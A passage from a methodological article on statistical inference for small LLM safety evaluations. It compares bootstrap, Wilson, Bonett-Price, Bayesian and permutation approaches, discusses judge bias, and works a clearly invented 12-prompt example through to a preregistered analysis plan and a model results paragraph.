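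If each method is run $R$ times, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$ between runs, the variance of the comparison increases by $2\sigma_r^2/R$. With a single run per method, a spread of 4.4 points, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek study, contributes $\sqrt{2} \times 4.4 = 6.2$ points to the standard error. Combining this with the 5.5 points from 50 prompts with five responses each gives a standard error of 8.3 points. A 15-point lead would then be 1.8 standard errors and no longer significant. If the claim concerns only the two trained models, the same lead is 2.7 standard errors.

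A team with only one run per method can still do this calculation by taking the spread between runs from similar published work. It can also report how large that spread would have to be to make the lead statistically insignificant. For a lead of 15 points and a prompt standard error of 5.5, the answer is about 3.8 points. With three runs per method, the team could roughly estimate the spread itself. The analysis should then count three runs for each method and, if most of the uncertainty comes from training, multiply the standard error by a number closer to 2.8 than 1.96.

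## Bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions

The bootstrap uses the team's own prompts to represent all the prompts the team could have written. Unlike a mixed model, it doesn't assume that differences between prompts follow a particular distribution. But a few dozen prompts can represent the full set poorly, and then the interval is usually too narrow.

### The percentile bootstrap for two methods

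The simplest version, applied to a paired comparison on n prompts, goes like this:

1. For each prompt, the analyst averages each method's responses and subtracts one average from the other.
2. The computer draws n prompts at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
3. It averages the differences for the prompts it drew.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
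5. It sorts the 10,000 averages. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

In the refusal example, only the SFT model refuses three prompts, only the DPO model refuses eight, and the two models agree on the other 39. DPO leads by 10 points, and the percentile interval runs from about −2 to +22. The paired standard error gives almost the same range, −3 to +23.

The percentile interval is slightly too narrow even when the data are well behaved. The resampled averages vary too little, by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, and the interval isn't widened to account for error in the estimated spread, as a t interval is. It is about 3% narrower than the t interval with 50 prompts and 18% narrower with 10. With 10 prompts, a nominal 95% interval covers the true difference only about 90% of the time, even if the differences are normally distributed.

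### Resampling whole prompts

Step 2 must keep each prompt together with all its responses from both methods. The table shows the effect of not doing so, using Miller's example with 50 prompts, five pass-or-fail responses per method, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' pass probabilities. The correct standard error is 5.5 points.

| What the computer draws | Standard error |
|---|---|
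| Whole prompts, with both methods' responses | 5.4 points |
| Prompts, separately for each method | 6.8 points |
| Single responses from each method's 250 | 4.5 points |
| Responses within each prompt, keeping all 50 prompts | 3.3 points |
| Whole prompts, then responses within each one | 6.3 points |

Drawing prompts separately for each method ignores the pairing between methods. Drawing single responses treats 250 related answers as independent. The procedure in the last row counts response noise twice, because the prompt averages already contain it.

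Resampling only within prompts measures only how much the score would change on these exact prompts. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that Anthropic has labelled charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without explaining exactly what it computed. Taken literally, the label means that the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

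If the prompts come in clusters, such as six paraphrases of one question, the computer should draw whole clusters.

### Other versions of the bootstrap

Several variants try to correct the percentile interval. The studentized bootstrap divides each resample's deviation by that resample's standard error, and takes cutoffs from the resulting distribution to replace the usual 1.96. The BCa bootstrap (bias-corrected and accelerated) moves the two percentiles to allow for bias and skew. The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to every value it draws, which widens the interval. The Bayesian bootstrap gives the prompts random weights instead of drawing some and leaving out others.

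Resampling cannot recover a kind of prompt or outcome that the sample lacks. This matters most for pass-or-fail scores near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all 50 harmful prompts, every resample also contains 50 refusals, and the percentile interval runs from 100% to 100%. The normal approximation also gives an interval of zero width, since $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ is zero when p is 1. Yet a model that refuses 98% of such requests will refuse all 50 with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36%.

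The bootstrap interval for a paired comparison also collapses to a single point when the two methods agree on every prompt. It can mislead when all the disagreements favour one method. Suppose DPO alone refuses four of the 50 prompts and SFT alone refuses none. No resample can then show SFT ahead, and only 1.5% of resamples contain none of the four prompts, so the percentile interval runs from +2 to +16 points and excludes zero. Yet if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

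### Coverage on simulated benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often bootstrap intervals contain the true pass rate. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual factor of 1.96 on large samples. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.

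For a single model, normal-approximation and percentile bootstrap intervals both contained the true pass rate less often than their nominal level. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval missed the true pass rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

In a second simulation, the questions came in clusters of varying difficulty. On small benchmarks, intervals based on clustered standard errors still contained the true value too rarely. In a third simulation, two models answered the same questions, usually with positively correlated results. The normal and bootstrap intervals for the difference between the models again contained the true difference too rarely.

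The Bayesian intervals did well in all three settings. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing any data, and updates it with the data. For one model with a uniform prior, S passes and F failures give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 50 passes out of 50, the interval runs from about 93% to just under 100%.

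The paired version needs a simulation, which draws 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation from the prior. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed numbers of prompts passed by both models, only one, or neither. The interval comes from the weighted differences in pass rate.

These simulations favoured the Bayesian intervals, because the true values came from the same distributions that the analysis used as its priors. When Bowyer and colleagues generated data from other distributions, the single-model Bayesian intervals became too wide on small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal approximation. When both models were fixed at the same pass rate, the paired Bayesian and paired normal intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian intervals did better when the models differed. So there is stronger evidence that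 normal intervals miss the true size of a difference than that they show a difference between equal models.

### A larger test of bootstrap intervals

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many more methods while building evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method automatically. The simulations covered pass-or-fail scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Some data were synthetic and deliberately difficult, with pass rates as extreme as 2% and 98% or nearly all disagreements favouring one model. For the rest, Arawjo drew small samples of questions from real benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's average as the true value.

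The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the difference between two models on paired pass-or-fail data.

| Interval | Synthetic, 30 items | Synthetic, 100 items | Real, 30 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 76.4% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 70.3% | 85.6% | 87.6% | 94.5% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 72.4% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 95.5% |
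| Smooth bootstrap | 81.1% | 91.5% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Paired Bayesian | 98.0% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Bonett-Price | 98.3% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and reports that no bootstrap variant reached nominal coverage on synthetic paired pass-or-fail data, even at 100. On real benchmarks, however, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 93.5% with 50 items and about 95% with 80. A team's data is closer to the synthetic cases if both its methods refuse nearly everything, and closer to the real benchmarks if their refusal rates are in the middle of the range.

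An interval with low coverage can still produce few false positives, because an interval that collapses to zero is correct when the methods are equal and wrong when they differ slightly. On synthetic pass-or-fail data with no true difference, the percentile interval excluded zero only 2.3% of the time. The studentized and BCa intervals had higher false positive rates, 8.6% and 7.2%, and the Bayesian bootstrap's rate was 27.9%.

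The percentile bootstrap's coverage falls only slightly short for other kinds of scores. With 50 items, it was 94.2% on continuous scores and 93.9% on ratings. The smooth bootstrap is the exception to Arawjo's warning, with coverage of 96.3% and 96.1%, but its intervals stay slightly too wide as the sample grows. An ordinary paired t interval covered 95.1% and 94.9%, so a team that averages several responses per prompt has little reason to prefer a bootstrap for a simple difference in means. However, the t interval's coverage fell well below 90% in a few very skewed cases.

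One of Arawjo's demonstrations shows how errors accumulate across comparisons. A small model sorted support tickets under eight different sets of instructions, with 20 tickets as the benchmark. Percentile intervals for the differences between instruction sets contained the true value in 88% of repeated draws, and BCa intervals did so in 82%. Even after a correction for multiple comparisons, at least one of the 28 pairwise bootstrap intervals missed the true value about 90% of the time. With the same correction, at least one Bonett-Price interval missed 0.6% of the time. However, the Bonett-Price intervals almost never ruled out even the worst instructions with 20 tickets, while with 80 tickets they did so 97% of the time.

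### The Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals

For one model's pass rate, both studies recommend the Wilson interval. The normal approximation calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate, which is what fails when that rate is 100%. Wilson's method asks which true rates θ would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that θ itself implies. Solving for θ gives

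$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed pass rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Passes out of 50 | Normal approximation | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% to 64% | 37% to 63% |
| 49 | 94% to 102% | 90% to 99.6% |
| 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

The choice between the normal and Wilson intervals hardly matters when the true pass rate is near 50%. With 50 prompts and a true rate of 50%, both 95% intervals contain the true rate 93.5% of the time, slightly less than intended because the number of passes must be a whole number. With a true rate of 98%, the normal interval contains it 64% of the time and the Wilson interval 92%.

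Comparing two methods on the same prompts needs a different formula. The weakness of the usual one is old news in medical statistics, where Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that existing methods for paired data performed inadequately. Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a simple repair. If b prompts pass only with method A and c only with method B, the analyst adds one to each count and two to the number of prompts:

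$$\tilde p_b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde p_c = \frac{c+1}{n+2}.$$

The interval for B's lead is then

$$(\tilde p_c - \tilde p_b) \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_b + \tilde p_c - (\tilde p_c - \tilde p_b)^2}{n+2}}.$$

With the two imaginary disagreements, one in each direction, the interval for 50 prompts with no real disagreements runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points instead of from 0 to 0. For the split of four to none, it runs from −1.3 to +16.7, so it includes zero, unlike the percentile bootstrap interval. For the split of eight to three, it runs from −3.7 to +23.0, close to the intervals from the other methods.

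Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval to the paired Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. In the worst synthetic case, the Bonett-Price interval contained the true difference 91.7% of the time and the Bayesian interval 89.0%. Bonett-Price is also much faster to compute. It excluded zero less often when there was no difference (1.2% against 2.3%), but it detected fewer real differences (20.4% against 24.4%). Both are far more reliable than a bootstrap on these data, so either is a defensible choice for 50 prompts.

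Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items, probably because its 10,000 random draws come from the prior, and fewer of them fit the results well enough to count as data accumulate. More draws should help. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, a Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing. It is safe, but it detected only 14.6% of real differences in Arawjo's simulations.

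### Where the bootstrap is still useful

Standard methods have problems too. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, argues that the usual rule of trusting a t interval from 30 observations is far too optimistic, and suggests 5,000 instead. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) found only three earlier studies in which a standard interval beat the best bootstrap method, and one of those used samples of just 13 and 15. This comparison favors the bootstrap, however, because the best method was picked after seeing the results, and an analyst has to choose one beforehand. Hesterberg also warns that the common percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples".

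The bootstrap's main advantage is flexibility. An analyst can resample clusters of prompts without writing down a formula for how the prompts in a cluster are related. This still requires a reasonable number of clusters. With only three, there are 27 equally likely draws, and three of those contain the same cluster three times.

It can also handle measures that aren't averages. Suppose a benchmark mixes harmful and harmless requests, and the team scores refusals with F1:

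$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

True positives (TP) are harmful requests that the model refuses, false positives (FP) are harmless requests that it refuses, and false negatives (FN) are harmful requests that it answers. F1 is computed from the totals of these rather than by averaging a score for each prompt, so the usual standard error doesn't apply directly. Bootstrapping only requires recomputing F1 for each resample.

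Bootstrap intervals are easy to compute but can be inaccurate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 on small benchmarks contained the true value less often than the nominal rate. Their Bayesian alternative adds one to each of the four counts, including the count of harmless requests the model answers, and draws many possible sets of proportions from the resulting distribution. Its intervals contained the true value at close to the nominal rate. For odds ratios, the bootstrap sometimes gave practically infinite intervals because a resample can contain a count of zero.

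A bootstrap over whole prompts or clusters is a sensible general method when there are a few hundred prompts. With only 50, it makes most sense for measures that have no good formula for an interval, preferably after the team has tested it on simulated data that resemble its own.

### Permutation tests

The bootstrap estimates how large the difference between methods might be. A permutation test also reshuffles the data, but it estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the method labels were interchangeable.

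For paired data, the test randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference, which is equivalent to swapping the two methods' scores on that prompt. It then averages the differences, and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average. With the split of four to none, only two of the 16 possible sign patterns are that extreme, so p = 0.125, whereas the bootstrap interval wrongly suggested a significant result.

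In Arawjo's simulations, the permutation test had an average Type I error rate of 4.8% on continuous scores, but it was overly cautious on ratings (2.7%) and pass-or-fail data (1.0%). McNemar's mid-p test detected 33.2% of real differences on pass-or-fail data, compared with 28.4% for the permutation test, and the paired t-test did better than the permutation test on ratings. Arawjo's default for continuous scores and ratings is the signed-rank test, but ranks and means can disagree. A team interested in the average can use the paired t-test, which had nearly the same error rates.

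Permutation tests are more attractive than bootstrap tests for comparing training runs, where samples are tiny. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated such comparisons and advised against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm and against permutation tests with fewer than ten. Hardly any alignment team has the budget for 50 runs per method.

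The lower limit for permutation tests partly reflects false positives that Colas and colleagues saw with fewer than five runs. A correctly implemented test doesn't have this problem when the two methods have the same distribution of scores, but with so few runs it can have too few possible outcomes. Six runs, three per method, can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10 and no result can be significant at 5%. With four runs per method, the smallest p-value is 0.029.

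### When the judge is biased

All these interval methods take the scores as given. If a judge model gives higher scores to one alignment method because of its style, the measured lead is the true lead plus the difference between the judge's average errors on the two alignment methods. Adding prompts doesn't remove that difference.

Arawjo gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six judge models scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' agreement with the human raters was 0.66 on weighted kappa, which by a common convention counts as "substantial agreement".

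Yet a rank test on the judges' scores gave p = 0.0002 for a difference between topics, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after correction. The judges were slightly too generous to essays on one topic and slightly too harsh on another. Kappa mostly reflects whether a judge can tell good essays from bad ones, and a judge can do that well while favouring one group.

Higher agreement can make false positives more common. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges rating on a five-point scale, false positives peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This may be because the test detects a judge's bias more easily when the judge is less noisy. How often this happens in practice depends on how biased real judges are towards particular methods.

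A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated scores, new style rules improved responses by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened them. Because the judge scored long responses higher, its scores fell by 0.08 points. The same could easily happen with alignment methods, which often change response length.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for this with a small set of human labels. People score both methods' responses to some of the prompts, which the team must pick at random and must not have used to tune the judge. The estimated lead is the judge's lead on the unlabelled prompts, plus the human lead minus the judge's lead on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge scores DPO 0.8 points ahead on the unlabelled prompts, and on the labelled ones the judge scores it 0.9 ahead and people score it 0.2 ahead. The corrected lead is then 0.8 +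 (0.2 − 0.9) = 0.1 points. The interval includes the uncertainty in the correction, and a refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores agree poorly with people's.

In the essay example, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the test with 300 different random samples of labelled essays, and the difference was significant 5.0% of the time, which is the expected rate for a 5% test when there is essentially no real difference.

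The correction saves the most labelling when there are many more judge scores than human ones. If ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores, $N_{\text{lab}}$ labelled items out of N are worth about

$$\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

human labels. For the essays, with ρ² = 0.42 and 30 labels among about 215 essays per topic, that is 47. On a benchmark of 50 prompts with the same judge, 30 labels would be worth only 36, so it would be better to have people score the other 20 prompts as well.

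## One twelve-prompt comparison analysed in several ways

The following data set is invented. Alignment methods A and B each produced one trained model. Both models answered the same 12 prompts five times, and a judge counted the safe responses.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 32 |
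| Method B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| B minus A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

A gave 32 safe responses out of 60, or 53.3%, and B gave 40, or 66.7%. B's rate was 13.3 percentage points higher. B did better than A on seven prompts, worse on two and equally well on three.

### Sixty responses or twelve prompts

An analyst who treats all 60 responses per method as independent gets a standard error of

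$$\sqrt{\frac{0.533 \times 0.467}{60} + \frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{60}} = 0.0886,$$

or 8.9 points. The lead is 1.50 standard errors, so p ≈ 0.13.

This calculation contains two errors that partly cancel. It treats related responses as independent, which makes the standard error too small. It also ignores the pairing, which makes the standard error too large because the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.79 across prompts. Correcting only the first error, by using each method's 12 prompt averages, gives a standard error of 13.4 points and p ≈ 0.33. Correcting both gives a standard error of 6.2 points, so the naive analysis understates the evidence for B here. It could overstate that evidence if the scores were less correlated across prompts.

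To get the paired figure, start with the differences in the last row of the table. They average 8/12 = 0.667 responses, and their squares add up to 18. Their variance is therefore

$$\frac{18 - 12 \times 0.667^2}{11} = 1.15,$$

and the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{1.15/12} = 0.310$ responses out of five, or 6.2 points. The t statistic is 0.667/0.310 = 2.15. With 11 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.054 and the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 27.0 points.

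The result depends heavily on individual responses. If B had given one more safe response to prompt 10, p would be 0.021, and if it had given one fewer to prompt 1, p would be 0.089. In Larsen's study of refusals, two judge models disagreed on about 11% of labels. At that rate, they would disagree on about 13 of the 120 responses here.

The standard error of 6.2 points may also be too low. The five responses to each prompt provide a separate estimate of response noise. If a method gave s safe responses out of five, the estimated variance of its pass rate on that prompt is (s/5)(1 − s/5)/4, which averages 0.035 for A and 0.033 for B across prompts. Response noise alone would then give the lead a standard error of $\sqrt{0.068/12}$, or 7.5 points. The paired standard error should be at least this large because it also includes real variation between prompts. The 6.2-point estimate was probably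 low by chance, which can easily happen with 12 differences. With a standard error of 7.5 points, p would be about 0.08.

### Three more tests on the same differences

A Shapiro-Wilk test on the 12 differences gives p ≈ 0.12, so an analyst who pretests for normality would go on to the t-test. If the differences had failed, the analyst would have switched to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The differences take only four values, so passing the normality test mostly reflects its low power with 12 observations.

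The exact Wilcoxon test leaves out the three zeros and ranks the other nine differences by size. The six differences of size 1 each get rank 3.5, and the three of size 2 each get rank 8. The ranks of the two negative differences add up to 7. If each sign were a coin toss, there would be 512 equally likely patterns. The negative ranks add up to 7 or less in 22 of them: one with no negatives, six with one small negative and 15 with two small negatives. Doubling for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 44/512, or 0.086.

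A sign test on the seven-to-two split gives a p-value of 2 × (1 + 9 + 36)/512 = 0.18. A permutation test, which flips the signs but keeps the average as its statistic, gives 50/512 = 0.098.

These p-values differ partly because one test is about the average lead, another about the symmetry of the differences, and another about how often B wins. A normality pretest can't show which of these the team wants to know.

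### No significant prompts

The largest gap on any prompt is two responses out of five. Fisher's exact test gives its smallest p-value, 0.44, on prompts 2 and 11, so no prompt shows a significant difference even before correction for multiple comparisons.

With 12 tests and a false discovery rate of 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for a single discovery is 0.05/12 = 0.0042, but five responses per method cannot produce a p-value below 0.0079. For any prompt to count as significant, at least two would have to show complete separation, with every response from one method scoring above every response from the other. Reporting that "the methods differ on 0 of 12 prompts" would be correct for these tests but would omit the 13-point average lead.

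### The same data in log-odds

Across A and B, three scores are 0 and six are 5, which makes their log-odds infinite. Adding 0.5 to every safe and unsafe count avoids this and gives average log-odds of 0.12 for A and 0.75 for B, a difference of 0.63 logits. Dividing that difference by the pooled standard deviation of 1.52 gives a Cohen's d of 0.41, while dividing by the standard deviation of the differences, 0.96, gives a $d_z$ of 0.66. Converting the overall odds ratio of 1.75 to d gives 0.31.

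Adding 0.05 instead nearly doubles the average difference, from 0.63 to 1.19 logits. Most of the increase comes from prompts 1, 2 and 11, where one method scored 0 or 5 and the other didn't. These three prompts make up 72% of the total difference with the larger constant and 82% with the smaller one. Prompt 6 has the same two-response gap as prompts 2 and 11 but gets much less weight, because neither of its scores is 0 or 5.

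Neither version of d changes much with the constant (0.42 and 0.66), because the standard deviations grow along with the average. A reader who sees only d wouldn't know that the shift in logits had almost doubled. In other data, the same change of constant can move d a lot.

The scale also affects significance. A paired t-test on the log-odds gives p ≈ 0.044 with either constant, compared with 0.054 on the pass rates. An analyst could justify the log-odds scale on general grounds, but choosing it after seeing both p-values would mean selecting the significant result.

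### Why the bootstrap interval excludes zero

A normal approximation to the bootstrap gives an interval from about 1.7 to 25.0 points. It excludes zero, while the t interval from the same differences includes it. The bootstrap interval is about 15% narrower, for two reasons:

- **The spread.** Resampling treats the 12 observed differences as the whole population, so it divides their squared deviations by 12 instead of 11. This lowers the standard error from 6.20 to 5.93 points.
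- **The multiplier.** The normal approximation extends the interval by 1.96 standard errors each way. The t interval uses 2.20, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from 12 values.

The multiplier has the larger effect, but correcting only one of the two would still leave zero just outside the interval. Only the t interval, which corrects both, includes zero. The full percentile bootstrap gives essentially the same limits as the approximation, because resampled leads can change only in steps of 1.67 points.

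The multiplier problem also affects standard formulas for large benchmarks. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages and recommends the paired standard error with a multiplier of 1.96. That is sound advice for a benchmark with many questions, but on these 12 prompts it gives an interval from 1.2 to 25.5 points and p ≈ 0.03.

Software can combine incompatible methods in one result. Chandrahas's evalci library computes the permutation test exactly for up to 12 items and reports a bootstrap interval alongside it. For these data, it would report a p-value of 0.098, which isn't significant, and an interval that excludes zero. Arawjo's evalstats package avoids the problem by reporting no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

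| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Paired difference, normal approximation | 0.03 |
| Paired t-test on log-odds | 0.044 |
| Paired t-test on pass rates | 0.054 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank, exact | 0.086 |
| Permutation test, exact | 0.098 |
| 60 independent responses per method | 0.13 |
| Sign test | 0.18 |
| Unpaired t-test on prompt averages | 0.33 |
| Fisher's test on each prompt, smallest value | 0.44 |

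A team without an analysis plan could argue for most of the analyses in these rows. The top two would let it report that B is significantly safer.

### The plan the team should have written

The team could have settled all of this before collecting any responses. A suitable plan fits on one page.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The difference in the rate of safe responses between these two trained models, at their normal temperature, on harmful requests like those in the benchmark |
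| Unit of analysis | The prompt: average each model's five responses, then subtract A's average from B's |
| Primary test | A two-sided paired t-test on those differences, at the 5% level |
| Interval | The 95% t interval for the average difference |
| Correction | None for the single primary comparison; Holm for all secondary ones, such as refusals of harmless requests; per-prompt findings count as exploratory |
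| Training runs | One per method for a claim about these two models; at least five per method for a claim about the methods |
| Number of prompts | 120 unrelated prompts, with five responses per model to each |
| Scoring | One judge model with fixed instructions for both methods; people also score both models' responses to 30 randomly chosen prompts |
| Publication | All prompts, responses, scores and code, the plan itself, and any departures from it |

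The t-test suits the estimand, which is an average, and its p-value always agrees with the t interval. For pass-or-fail scores, Arawjo chooses McNemar's mid-p test over Wilcoxon partly because Wilcoxon disagreed with the recommended interval about three times as often as McNemar's test did.

The number of prompts comes from Miller's formula for power. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Before it has any data, it could borrow the assumptions of Miller's example with correlated pass probabilities. They imply a variance of 1/6 for single responses from each model, and 1/12 for real differences in the lead between prompts. (Miller's paper uses 1/9 for the second figure, but its own formula gives 1/12.) With five responses per prompt,

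$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times \left(\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1/6}{5} + \frac{1/6}{5}\right)}{0.10^2} \approx 118.$$

On the same assumptions, a comparison on 12 prompts can reliably detect only differences of about 31 points or more, so the study was likely to be inconclusive from the start.

The 12-prompt data could only partly serve as a pilot for the larger study. The response variances, 0.175 and 0.167, are close to the assumed 1/6, but the data don't give a usable estimate of how much the lead varies between prompts, because the variation expected from response noise alone exceeds the variation observed. If the lead were identical on every prompt, 53 prompts would be enough, but planning for 120 is safer.

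Adding prompts after seeing p = 0.054 and retesting until the result is significant raises the false positive rate above 5%, so the plan fixes the number of prompts in advance. The new test should also leave out the 12 pilot prompts, since their result is the reason for running it.

A claim about the methods needs more training runs, but not necessarily more responses. The team could train five models per method and collect one response per prompt from each, which still gives five responses per prompt for each method. If scores varied between runs by 4.4 points, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek study, the smallest detectable difference on 120 prompts would rise from about 10 points to about 13. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. The analysis would also need a term for the training run, since a paired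 t-test over prompts leaves that variation out.

Arawjo recommends checking the judge against at least 30 human-labelled items per condition. The team would report the lead before and after correcting for the judge's errors.

### A model results paragraph

If the 12 prompts were all the team had, an honest report could read as follows:

Models A and B each answered 12 prompts five times. A's responses were safe 53.3% of the time and B's 66.7%, a difference of 13.3 percentage points (standard error 6.2, 95% t interval −0.3 to 27.0, paired t(11) = 2.15, p = 0.054). The models' scores had a correlation of 0.79 across prompts. B did better on seven prompts, worse on two and equally well on three. Neither model gave a safe response to prompt 7. These data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to a large advantage for B. Each method had only one training run, so a difference between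 these two models wouldn't establish that method B is better. A judge model scored all responses, and no human has checked its labels. The team chose this analysis after collecting the data.

The interval is compatible with both a negligible lead and a large one, so the paragraph contains neither the phrase "marginally significant" nor a claim that the methods perform equally well. The last sentence matters because without it, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.054 was the only p-value the team calculated.

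Most of the numbers follow the format Miller suggests for comparing models, which lists the difference, its standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation between scores. Miller also recommends stating the number of questions and, if they come in groups, the number of groups. A reader can recalculate the paired standard error from the correlation and each model's standard error.

### How the plan compares with official guidance

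The US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary, voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalising results beyond their intended scope. The plan and the results paragraph follow both recommendations.

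That advice doesn't specify which interval to use, though. The t interval and the bootstrap interval both quantify uncertainty, but they lead to opposite conclusions on the invented data. Arawjo complains more generally that recent guidance recommends statistics but often leaves researchers to choose the methods.

NIST's other report, on statistical models, is more specific about the estimand and argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The plan's main assumptions are that the prompts are unrelated and that they represent the requests the team cares about. A t-test can't check either assumption, so the team should publish how it wrote or selected the prompts.

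According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft guide also suggests reporting results for individual items as well as averages. The comment recommends that NIST also ask for the variation between repeated attempts, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, on the grounds that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably.

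Prompt 7 supports their point. Both models failed it all five times, so it contributes nothing to B's lead, but it may be the most important prompt for anyone deciding whether to release either model. Prompt 11 is also worth reading closely, because B gave two fewer unsafe responses than A but still gave three.

The plan matches several recommendations from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, including that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, use the same scoring criteria for every model, and validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The NAAIMES guidance explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help a team decide what to conclude from p = 0.054. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, similarly recommends reporting uncertainty, limitations,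 possible sources of error, the purpose of the evaluation and the configuration of the model.

A comparison of alignment methods needs more guidance on training runs than this offers. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, but they used the same finished agent each time instead of training a new one.
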